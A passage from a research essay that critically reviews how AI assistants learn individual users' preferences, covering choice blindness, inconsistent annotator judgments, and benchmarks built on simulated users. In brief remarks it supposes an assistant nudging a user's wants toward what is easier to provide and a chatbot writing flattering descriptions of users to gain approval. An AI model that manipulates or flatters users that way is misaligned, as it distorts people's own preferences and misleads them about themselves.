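But somebody must decide what counts as informed. Suppose the assistant first shows the student some essays by applicants who won places, and she then wants harsh criticism. If it had first shown her how many students give up writing after harsh comments, she might have wanted encouragement. Both kinds of information are true and relevant, so by choosing which to present first, the assistant partly determines the preference it then satisfies.

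Second-order desires don't avoid this problem. The student may wish to do without praise because a teacher mocked her for liking it, and then the wish is hardly more her own than the liking was. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats informed preferences as a partial solution. They work well when a person's preferences change because she learned something, since the later preference rests on better information. But people's preferences also change when they take up an art and come to appreciate it, when they drift, or when they adapt to an addictive environment. In such cases, neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed. If an assistant serves whatever the person wants now, it may have an incentive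 to shift her wants towards things that are easier to provide.

This account has so far defined a value as what a person would endorse on reflection, and that definition runs into the same difficulty. It can still be useful, because it is sometimes hard to dispute that a person has become better informed. If the student's third paragraph contradicts her first, a pick she makes after seeing the contradiction is better evidence of what she wants from feedback than a pick she made before. Developers can act on cases like this without a complete theory of reflection.

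### Choices and the reasons behind them

A more radical objection is that preferences are the wrong target, because a value is a reason for choosing and a choice only partly expresses it. Sen argued that a single ranking cannot represent a person's interests, sense of duty and actual choices all at once. In one of his examples, a guest takes an apple if the bowl holds two but not if it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude.

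No pair of fixed scores for "apple" and "nothing" reproduces both choices. A reward model can reproduce them if it takes the contents of the bowl as an input, as reward models for chatbots take the prompt. But a model fitted to choices from fruit bowls doesn't help predict what the guest will do about the last free chair in a waiting room, while anyone who knows he is polite can guess. Knowing the reason for a choice helps with cases unlike those already seen, which is where the value hypotheses about the student differ.

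*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* develops this into a model of how people decide. They first evaluate the options by separate concepts, such as honesty or humour, then weigh these evaluations against one another before acting. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes yields no overall ranking. When a deadline leads the student to pick criticism over praise, her values may not have changed. She may still judge one reply more accurate and the other more encouraging, as she did before, but give accuracy more weight.

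In the model, a person can also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she is forced to pick one, a reward model will record that option as having the higher score.

The shared basis functions described earlier seem a natural way to represent values, with one score per value and personal weights to combine the scores. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn such weights on named values, but only for simulated agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats this approach as a first approximation. Fixed weights miss the change before a deadline, and a concept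 such as helpfulness is hard to reduce to a feature of the text. Judging whether a comment helps the student requires working out what she is trying to do and whether the comment gets her closer to it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, and treating the user's preferences as information the assistant needs for the job. A good assistant giving a student feedback on her essay, for example, doesn't presume to be certain of what she values, and leaves a hard choice to her after helping her understand it. Somebody has to write these standards, and the paper proposes that everyone with a stake in them negotiate them. This might produce a sensible policy on essay feedback, but it gives other people a say in what the student gets, which is what those who defend aligning assistants with users' actual preferences wanted to prevent.

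The argument from reasons best explains why the student's picks can be informative and still mislead, but it also makes her values harder to observe. A system can record her picks directly, but it can only infer her reasons from what she says about those picks and from how they change from one situation to another.

### Preferences that the question helps to form

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options in advance, and instead build a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to judgments of AI responses.

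Part of the evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. Suppose one bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, both are worth about $3.95. Many people who choose the safer of two such bets put a higher price on the riskier one, probably because they start from the amount they could win when they set a price but give more weight to the odds when they choose. A system that learned from their choices would then rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices, even though neither set of answers is careless.

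Wording has similar effects. People respond differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

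A preference formed on the spot may still express a value. If the student had no view about tone until the assistant asked, she may well have based one on something she cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and describe such answers as a weak signal. They think that if an annotator prefers reply A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on that as a mild preference, as the Bradley–Terry model does. They worry about answers that have no preference behind them, or that vary with features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the replies.

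### How often people repeat a judgment

Asking people the same question twice can show how settled their preferences are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the clearest measurement for AI responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other didn't, and the researchers selected pairs that differed substantially. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

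Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). If they had first called a response much better, they favoured it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% if they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could explain this difference. Some of the 24 changed answers may have been changes to "about the same", which was an option on the scale, rather than reversals.

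A simple model shows what a repeat rate of 68% means for personalisation. Suppose there is one response in each pair that a person really prefers, and she picks it with probability q on each occasion, independently. She then gives the same answer twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Even a reward model that correctly identified the response she really preferred in every pair would then predict only 80% of her picks, so held-out accuracy much above that would be suspicious. Singling out one of a hundred value hypotheses would take at least 24 comparisons, by the earlier calculation in bits. If some pairs are harder for her than others, the average q is below 0.8 and these estimates are too optimistic.

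People can be more consistent than this. In an unrelated test, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were. When they rated 24 pairs again, they gave the same overall rating for 16 and were never more than one point off. Similarity is arguably easier to judge than preference, because a rater doesn't have to decide which of several good qualities matters most.

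In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a longer test with moral choices. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and some pairs appeared in every session, each time in a different layout. For each repeated pair, the researchers measured the share of times a participant picked the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

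In the larger of their two studies, which analysed data from 52 participants, the score was about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% for controversial ones. A participant gave the same answer to a controversial pair on any two occasions about 80% of the time, by a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads. That is higher than the 68% for AI responses, but the tasks are too different for the gap to be very informative. Only 5 of the 52 always gave the same answer to each of the six repeated pairs.

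Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one of the controversial pairs, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Participants also changed their minds more often when the two patients came out nearly equal under the weights inferred from their other answers. We would expect this if people's values are fairly stable but their reasons for choosing each patient are sometimes almost balanced.

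Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed over all possible pairs of patients. Simple models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of the pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. To measure how much disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed on 89%. So even with 60 comparisons per session, models of the same person on different days are only modestly more alike than models of different people. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to the answers from all of each person's sessions.

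Ghafouri and colleagues found greater inconsistency, but in scores on a 100-point scale rather than in comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers examined 44 such repeats and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They selected repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. The classification also depended largely on the content being rated. For example, unstable ratings of a greeting counted as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about.

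Their analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, is a better guide to how often a person rates equivalent prompts differently. In 281 cases, one person had rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

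Leaving out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, because these annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the rating scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the link still makes it harder to assume that inconsistency is random noise that cancels out.

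Consistent answers don't prove that a person holds a value either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both will repeat their judgments reliably, and their different readings of the question will look like different values. The student who always picks the shorter reply would also be consistent, whether she values brevity or is reading on her phone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest further signs of a genuine preference, including whether it survives rewording, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do outside the survey.

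### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice to them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues called this choice blindness. In their 2005 experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

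*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people each compared pairs of responses and explained their choices on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

One participant had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by tracing the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet. The participant praised this rejected response for being specific and accurate.

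Wu takes such results as evidence that preferences in RLHF depend on how people are asked. The results clearly show that the reasons people give for a pick are not always the reasons they had, but they are weaker evidence that the picks were arbitrary. Participants had just read two unfamiliar texts about questions they hadn't asked, and the second page didn't show the texts side by side, so some may have forgotten which was which. Others wrote reasons that fitted their original pick, as if they remembered it but hadn't noticed the swap. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. A developer would also record the original pick, so overlooking a swap on the next page doesn't make the training data wrong.

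People may notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, participants noticed only a third to a half of the swaps, but this is well above the rates for faces and AI responses. The student would probably notice if the assistant said she had chosen a comment on her essay that she had thought was wrong.

The effects on later choices are more worrying for personalisation. Wu cites studies in which people went on to prefer the faces they had been told they chose, and in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. An assistant that tells the student "you prefer encouraging feedback" may therefore create that preference, even if the assistant inferred it from noise. Users can read and correct a written persona, but choice blindness suggests that they will accept some false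 descriptions.

Wu also trained reward models on data in which some labels had been deliberately reversed. Reversing a random tenth of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% changed 23% of that model's preferences when the reversed pairs were the clearest ones, and 40% when they were the closest. In the kidney study, people changed their answers most often on close calls. If the same is true when people compare AI responses, their inconsistency does more harm than the same number of random errors would, and accuracy may fall too little to reveal the harm.

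### Asking for more than a choice

If the student's comparisons don't show whether she values candour or harshness, the system can ask for her reasons. Even one sentence from her, such as "this one found the contradiction in my third paragraph", would be evidence for candour. Because of choice blindness, the reason she gives may not be her real one, but the system can test it by asking her to choose between a gentle, candid reply and a harsh, evasive one.

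Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people about their preferences. The model asks open-ended questions or invents borderline cases, and uses the answers to predict the person's decisions. They tried this on recommending articles, moral judgments and specifying which email addresses are valid. The interviews were often more informative than labelled examples or instructions that people wrote themselves, and participants said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

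This result is encouraging and shows that questions can be an efficient way to learn stated preferences, but the measure of success was again how well the system predicted people's decisions. A consideration that occurs to someone only during an interview may be a value she had overlooked or one that the question suggested to her, and correct predictions in the same session can't show which.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to infer people's values from their choices and written reasons together. They start from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, a value that influenced a choice should appear in the reasons the person gives.

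Their data come from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In it, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators marked the values each explanation mentioned, and the researchers kept the five most common, which included cost-effectiveness, cooperation and self-determination.

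The method that uses choices alone has a table of which values each policy serves, and it scores each value by adding up the points a person gives to the policies that serve it. Suppose someone gives six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. All six serve cost-effectiveness, which scores 100, and four serve cooperation, which scores 80. The combined method adjusts the table for each person. If a person's explanation for a policy mentions cooperation but not cost-effectiveness, although their choices ranked cost-effectiveness higher, the points for that policy no longer count towards cost-effectiveness.

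Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices with explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. The method that used explanations alone did nearly as well as the combined one.

This improvement is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Because the table links cost-effectiveness to every policy, the choices-only method ranks it first, or tied for first, for everyone, whatever they choose. The evaluators also read the explanations that the better methods used, so they were likely to agree with those methods to some extent. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made, and the researchers did not ask the participants themselves. Liscio and colleagues also simulated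 a system that first checks its estimates for the people whose choices and explanations conflict most. This worked no better than checking people at random.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) go further in the same direction in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot asks a participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult message, for example from someone considering an abortion, and keeps asking what the participant would pay attention to and why. It condenses the answers into a value card, a short description of what someone with that value pays attention to when choosing. Participants then judge for pairs of cards whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgments link the cards into a moral graph that shows which values many participants consider wiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the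 method as one of the first steps towards aligning AI systems with principles instead of preferences.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% said the process represented them well, and about as many considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. With this method, the other participants decide what counts as informed. This is reasonable for a model that serves everybody, which is what Klingefjord and colleagues designed the graph for. For a personal assistant, it would mean that strangers help decide whether the student's wish for encouragement is a value she should grow out of.

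A personal version could leave out the graph and let her correct her own card and judge whether it describes her. But given the experiments on choice blindness, her approval is only moderate evidence that the card is accurate, and a chatbot might well get more approval by writing flattering cards.

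## Tests with simulated users

Developers decide in advance what a simulated user prefers, so they can compare a system's estimate with the true preferences. They can't do this with a real student, because nobody can look up what the student wants from feedback. A simulated user can be a formula that scores responses or a language model playing a persona. Sometimes a dataset whose labels all follow one criterion takes the user's place. The simulated user supplies a few comparisons and the system adapts to them. The developer then checks how well the adapted system predicts the remaining comparisons, or how often the simulated user prefers its responses.

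Tests with simulated users show whether a method can recover differences in preference that a developer has built in. If one simulated user prefers candour and another prefers praise, a method that can't tell them apart after fifty comparisons will probably fail with people too. Passing the test doesn't show that real users differ in this way, or that they answer consistently enough for the method to detect the difference. Simulated preferences are therefore most useful as a control, which is how Eldagla and colleagues use them alongside data from real people.

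### Datasets in the place of users

Lee and colleagues test HyRe on 32 targets, none of which is a real individual. Fifteen are subsets of RewardBench, each covering a type of task such as programming or refusing dangerous requests. Five are reading levels, from elementary school to expert. For these, GPT-4 wrote explanations of the same topic, and the preferred one is whichever better suits the level. Ten are synthetic personas. The last two are the halves of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Human annotators compared responses for helpfulness in one half and for harmlessness in the other, but each half pools the judgments of many annotators who were applying the same criterion.

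Lee and colleagues adapted three existing reward models to RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version got right. The researchers used the test answers to find the best possible weights.

| Reward model | Unadapted | Equal weights | 1 example per subset | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best possible weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older 2B model | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
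| Newer 2B model | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8B model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Lee and colleagues say that HyRe beats the best reward models of both sizes with one to five examples per subset. For the newer 2B model, one example made the result worse than no adaptation, and five examples put it ahead by 0.1 percentage points. With ten examples it gained 1.3 points overall, but its accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 77.2% to 74.7%. HyRe also had an advantage over the fixed reward models because it received labelled examples from each subset before the test. Results with the best possible weights suggest that the heads contain more useful variation than ten examples can identify, but those weights were chosen using the test answers, so they partly fit chance patterns in the test set.

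Lee and colleagues also claim a 20% improvement in accuracy across the 32 targets. They plot these results but don't tabulate them, and most of the gains in their tables are much smaller. The closest is the rise on DoNotAnswer from 58.6% to 71.3%, a relative gain of 22%.

The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data are the closest this collection comes to two users with conflicting values. A model fine-tuned on harmlessness got 73.3% of the harmlessness comparisons right but only 32.1% of the helpfulness ones. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the two sets of labels often conflict. HyRe's gains over the original reward model were smaller than the gains over equal weights given earlier. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.7% on harmlessness and from 68.0% to 68.4% on helpfulness.

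According to Lee and colleagues, adapting to one half maintains or slightly improves accuracy on the other. But in their table, adapting to harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% with equal weights to 64.2%. We would expect some loss if the criteria conflict, and fine-tuning caused a far larger one. However, HyRe also adapted only slightly to harmlessness.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better reward model leads to better responses, using summaries that people had rated. The reward model chose among several summaries of the same text, and its choice counted as a win if people had rated it above the alternative. Random choice wins 50% of the time. The ensemble won 61.4% with equal weights, 60.0% after one example and 63.5% after sixteen. Most of the improvement over random choice came from having a reward model at all, and adapting it to sixteen examples added about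 two points. The ratings measure how good people in general found the summaries, so this gain doesn't show that HyRe learned an individual reader's taste.

An alternative is to put the same examples into a language model's prompt. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 64.7% right on DoNotAnswer and 82.2% on a set of refusals, while HyRe got 71.3% and 95.2%. But HyRe's equal-weight ensemble had already scored 88.9% on the refusals, so much of its lead there came from starting with a specialised reward model.

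### Users built from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, construct simulated users from ten existing reward models. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each, all from language models that were among the strongest at the time. They wanted every response to be good, so that choosing between them would be a matter of taste. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores, with random weights:

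R_u(x, y) = Σ_b w_b RM_b(x, y)

Each user's weights are positive and sum to 1. The setting α controls how evenly they are spread. If α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and the population splits into ten clusters. If α is large, every user is close to the average, so they all agree.

Simulated users built by weighting ten reward models disagree with each other more than personas do. Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model descriptions of 1,000 invented people and had it score the responses for each one. A single response won a majority of these personas' votes on nearly 90% of the prompts, compared with about half the prompts for the weighted users. On roughly 60% of the prompts, at least five of the eight responses were each the favourite of at least one weighted user, compared with about 30% of the prompts for the personas.

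More disagreement does not make a population of simulated users more realistic, since two reward models can disagree because one has a quirk that no person shares. To test realism, Zollo and colleagues had their population answer survey questions that Americans had already answered. They scored the match as 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, and got 0.839, higher than any language model in the original survey study. But a match between two populations doesn't show that any simulated user answers like an actual person. The population also matched people earning less than $30,000 (0.838) almost exactly as well as people earning $100,000 or more (0.831), so it captures little of what distinguishes these groups. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a difficult testing ground for methods, and do not claim that these users closely resemble people.

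The formula favours methods such as LoRe, which describe users with the same kind of weighted sum. A test on these users can show how quickly such a method finds the weights, but not how well it works for a person whose preferences have a different structure, such as a guest who won't take the last apple.

Zollo and colleagues also found that personalisation can appear to work when it hasn't. They gave a language model with 8 billion parameters up to five examples from a user's history and scored its new responses with that user's formula. Showing only the responses the user liked most gave the best results, but showing the least-liked responses, falsely labelled as favourites, also gave better results than showing no examples. The likely reason is that every example came from a stronger language model, so even the least-liked ones showed how to write better answers. An improvement over an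 unpersonalised model may therefore have nothing to do with the user. A fairer control would be to adapt the model to somebody else's comparisons and see whether the improvement disappears.

### Language models playing personas

The ten personas among HyRe's targets come from PERSONA, a 2024 dataset by Castricato and colleagues that contains 1,000 invented people with 200 comparisons each. One of the ten that Lee and colleagues sampled is a one-year-old boy from Missouri who is learning to walk, likes to play with his food and is listed as highly conscientious. Another is a student with an income of minus $60,000. A label for which chatbot answer the one-year-old prefers can only reflect what a person or language model associates with his description.

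Singh and colleagues took more care to make their personas coherent. For a test on general questions, they created 1,500 personas, starting from age, gender and location. Language models wrote answers from different viewpoints, so a question about learning to cook might get one answer recommending videos and another recommending a class. A language model then picked which of two answers each persona would prefer. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed.

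Many descriptions did not determine which answer the persona would prefer. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When this happened, a language model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that later picks would be consistent. This lowered the average entropy of a pick from 0.64 nats (equivalent to a 66–34 split between the two answers) to 0.13 nats (a 97–3 split). Singh and colleagues also regenerated data if the personas disagreed with one another too much, because their method needs some common structure to learn from.

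The resulting simulated users suit the method. By the earlier calculation in bits, singling out one of a hundred value hypotheses takes at least 24 comparisons from a person whose picks match her real preference 80% of the time. With simulated users whose picks have 0.13 nats of entropy each, nine could be enough. The number of comparisons needed in such a simulation is therefore a poor guide to the number a person would have to make.

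On new personas and new questions, FSPO's responses beat those of the original model 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user. The original model won 90.9% of the time when its prompt contained the true description, so the comparisons seem almost as useful as the description. But a model fine-tuned with the same training rule but without FSPO's few-shot setup won 72.4% of the time, so a large part of the gain may be general improvement. In a test with five reading levels, the original model won 92.4% of the time with a user's comparisons in its prompt, and FSPO won 97.8%. Singh and colleagues' reported average of 87% combines tasks on which personalisation added quite different amounts.

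Shen and colleagues tested BPM with six personas for radiology summaries, six for image captions and seven for stories. Their specialists and various mixtures of them wrote the outputs to compare. A language model given a description of the persona chose between two outputs, again in both orders, and a comparison counted towards the budget only if the model chose the same output both times. A persona that supplied 100 comparisons may therefore have judged many more pairs.

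The table gives BPM's win rate in per cent against each alternative after 100 comparisons per persona. The rates exclude ties and pairs for which the judge's answer depended on presentation order.

| Alternative | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal mixture of specialists | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Base model without specialists | 76.8 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Mixture with a single regularised estimate of the weights | 74.9 | 72.1 | 57.3 |
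| Mixture with weights inferred from the persona's description | 59.6 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| Mixture with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Model fine-tuned on the persona's comparisons | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

BPM beat the equal mixture on all three tasks, so it clearly used the comparisons. The third row stands in for the way PReF and LoRe estimate a user's weights, but it doesn't test either method directly, because they learn their basis functions from other people and don't merge specialists.

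The last two rows are less favourable to BPM. The personas preferred outputs produced with maximum-likelihood weights, which come from the same choice formula as BPM's but use no prior. BPM's weights varied less from one sample of 100 comparisons to another, which Shen and colleagues present as its advantage. That stability may matter to a user who doesn't want her assistant to change with every new batch of choices. Fine-tuning did best on captions by a wide margin, but it requires training a separate model for every user.

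### When the judge also played the user

In BPM's main test, the same language model supplied a persona's comparisons and judged the results, with the persona's description in its prompt both times. Singh and colleagues also used one scoring procedure to label the comparisons and to compute the win rates. This inflates results, because a language model's judgments also reflect preferences that no description mentions, and a method gets credit for matching them.

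Suppose the description adds one point to the reward for blunt replies, and the language model adds one point for longer replies, whichever persona it plays. A system trained on the model's choices will write replies that are both blunt and long. If these score one point higher than ordinary replies on each quality, the simulated user prefers them 88% of the time. A person who fits the description but doesn't care about length would prefer them 73% of the time. FSPO's win rate over an unpersonalised model was lower with real people than with simulated users, at about 70%, but those people also differed from the personas in many other ways.

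Replacing the judge is a partial remedy. Shen and colleagues repeated their story test with a different language model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge, and BPM still beat the equal mixture. But gpt-oss-20b had also supplied some of the study's reward scores, so it was not fully independent of the system it judged. Two language models may also share preferences, such as favouring longer answers.

A better check is to have two personas judge the same pair of outputs, one adapted to each. If the language model favours longer text regardless of the persona description, that bias affects both verdicts equally and can't explain why they differ. Shen and colleagues did this for six selected pairs of personas, and in every pair each persona preferred the output adapted to its own comparisons. This is stronger evidence that BPM carries a planted difference through to its output than the 91.7% figure is.

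Another test used five personas built from explicit weights on a list of writing criteria, which BPM never received. A follow-up test gradually shifted the weights behind the comparisons from literary fiction towards genre fiction, while the judges stayed the same. BPM's stories did progressively worse with the literary judge and generally better with the genre judge, a pattern that a general improvement in quality would not produce.

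A separate simulation tested BPM's uncertainty ranges. Shen and colleagues drew true weights and temperatures from BPM's own prior and generated picks with its choice formula. BPM's ranges for each weight divided by the temperature should contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

These figures show that the calculation works when all its assumptions are true, but not that BPM learned much from ten comparisons. Ranges based on the prior alone had about the same coverage, as they must when the true weights come from that prior. Changing the prior reduced coverage in some settings. A real student's weights, if she has any, don't come from a distribution a developer chose, so the 88.9% figure is no reason to expect the same coverage for her.

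### Responses written to fit a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that real users asked about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each of the 2,830 questions comes with a rubric, which lists the points an answer should address for that user, based on the needs the user had stated. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. The benchmark treats the first as the user's preference, although no user compared the two.

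Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the rubrics, the preferred responses averaged at least 4.8 in every subject area and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two responses are equally good in general and differ only in personal fit.

The best reward model got 75.9% of the comparisons right in its best subject area, and Ma and colleagues infer that current models struggle with personalisation. But the reward models received no information about the user, so if the two responses differed only in personal fit, they could do no better than 50%. The 75.9% therefore measures how often the response written for the rubric is also the better answer for anyone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, giving the example of a rubric about talking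 to a supervisor that coincides with ordinary professional advice. Even a classifier that saw only how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time.

Gemini-3-Flash, which had written both responses, scored highest, possibly because the preferred responses matched its own criteria for a good answer. It was right 98% to 99% of the time when its prompt included the rubrics, which confirms that the labels follow the rubrics but not that the users would agree with them.

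Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models with and without a profile of the user's earlier questions. The profile helped in 12 of 15 cases when the network had 8 billion parameters. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters and no profile was the most accurate of all these models in every subject area, scoring between 69% and 71%. Adding the profile made it less accurate.

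A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was also only a weak guide to its usefulness. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each choose the best of 16 new responses, and another language model graded the chosen responses against the user's rubric. The least accurate reward model made the second-best choices. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings, though six models are too few to estimate it well.

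Because each user contributes only one question, the benchmark can't test how well a method learns from a user's comparisons. Ma and colleagues had to change the methods to run them on it. PAL normally fits weights to a new user's picks, but here a network predicted the weights from the user's profile. This version scored between 52% and 57% with 8 billion parameters, which is little evidence of how PAL would do with even ten comparisons from a user.

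## Tests with real people

Researchers test personalisation on real people in two ways. One is to fit a reward model to some of the choices each person has already made and check how well it predicts the rest. The other is to ask people for a few comparisons, generate new responses to suit each person, and have them judge the results. Personalisation has brought small gains or none in the first kind of test. In the second, people preferred the personalised responses about two times out of three.

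### Two datasets that record who chose what

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, keeps each person's answers separate, while most preference datasets pool them. Its 1,500 participants in 75 countries talked with language models, often about contested values, and scored several responses to the same message. Researchers turn these scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues, for example, pair the highest-scored response in each interaction with the lowest-scored. PRISM has little data on each person, with an average of 5.7 conversations. Two participants also seldom judged the same pair of responses, because each held their own conversations.

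PRISM includes a profile of each participant, covering demographics, preferences about language models and personal values, so researchers can compare what people choose with what they say about themselves. Lee, Kweon and colleagues did this indirectly to test VRF, their method that describes each user by a probability distribution. GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses in different styles to a participant's question, and a reward model fitted to that participant's earlier choices picked one. GPT-5.1 then read the participant's profile and judged whether this response suited the person better than the one picked by an unpersonalised reward model.

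VRF's picks suited the profiles more often than the other personalised methods' picks did, even for participants with only three to five earlier comparisons. This suggests that people's choices agree to some extent with their descriptions of themselves. The extent is hard to tell because the published win rates are relative to the lowest one in the test. Participants also never saw the responses, so the results are a language model's predictions of what would suit somebody with that profile.

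Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries, and has far more data on some of them. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 participants who each had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, half of whom had 225 or more. This makes it a good dataset for testing whether people's preferences differ in ways that a reward model can learn.

### Separating personal from shared preferences

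A personalised reward model can beat an unpersonalised one without learning anything personal, if it has merely learned what most people in the dataset like. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two possibilities with Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It uses LoRe's formula, but each user's weights are the sum of a shared part w̄ and a personal part δ_u, and either can be negative:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

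In an earlier example, the student's picks gave her a weight of 0.40 on praise and 1.08 on brevity. If the population's weights were 0.5 on each, her personal part, δ_u, would be −0.10 for praise and +0.58 for brevity. Eldagla and colleagues test what the personal parts contribute by fitting the whole model, setting every δ_u to zero and measuring the accuracy again.

On Community Alignment, an existing reward model got 64.0% of the held-out comparisons right without fitting, and RBD got about 67%. Setting the personal parts to zero lowered RBD's accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, less than the spread of 0.19 between runs. The three-point improvement therefore came from the shared part.

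Removing the training penalty on large personal parts made no difference, which suggests that the penalty was not suppressing them. Personal weights also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. The small spread between runs makes it unlikely that the tests missed a gain of a whole percentage point for these users, but it does not measure how the result would vary with a different sample of 200 people.

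New users are the more relevant case for a system that starts from a few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part of the model to 140 users, froze it, and learned only a personal part for each of 60 others. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons the model predicted correctly.

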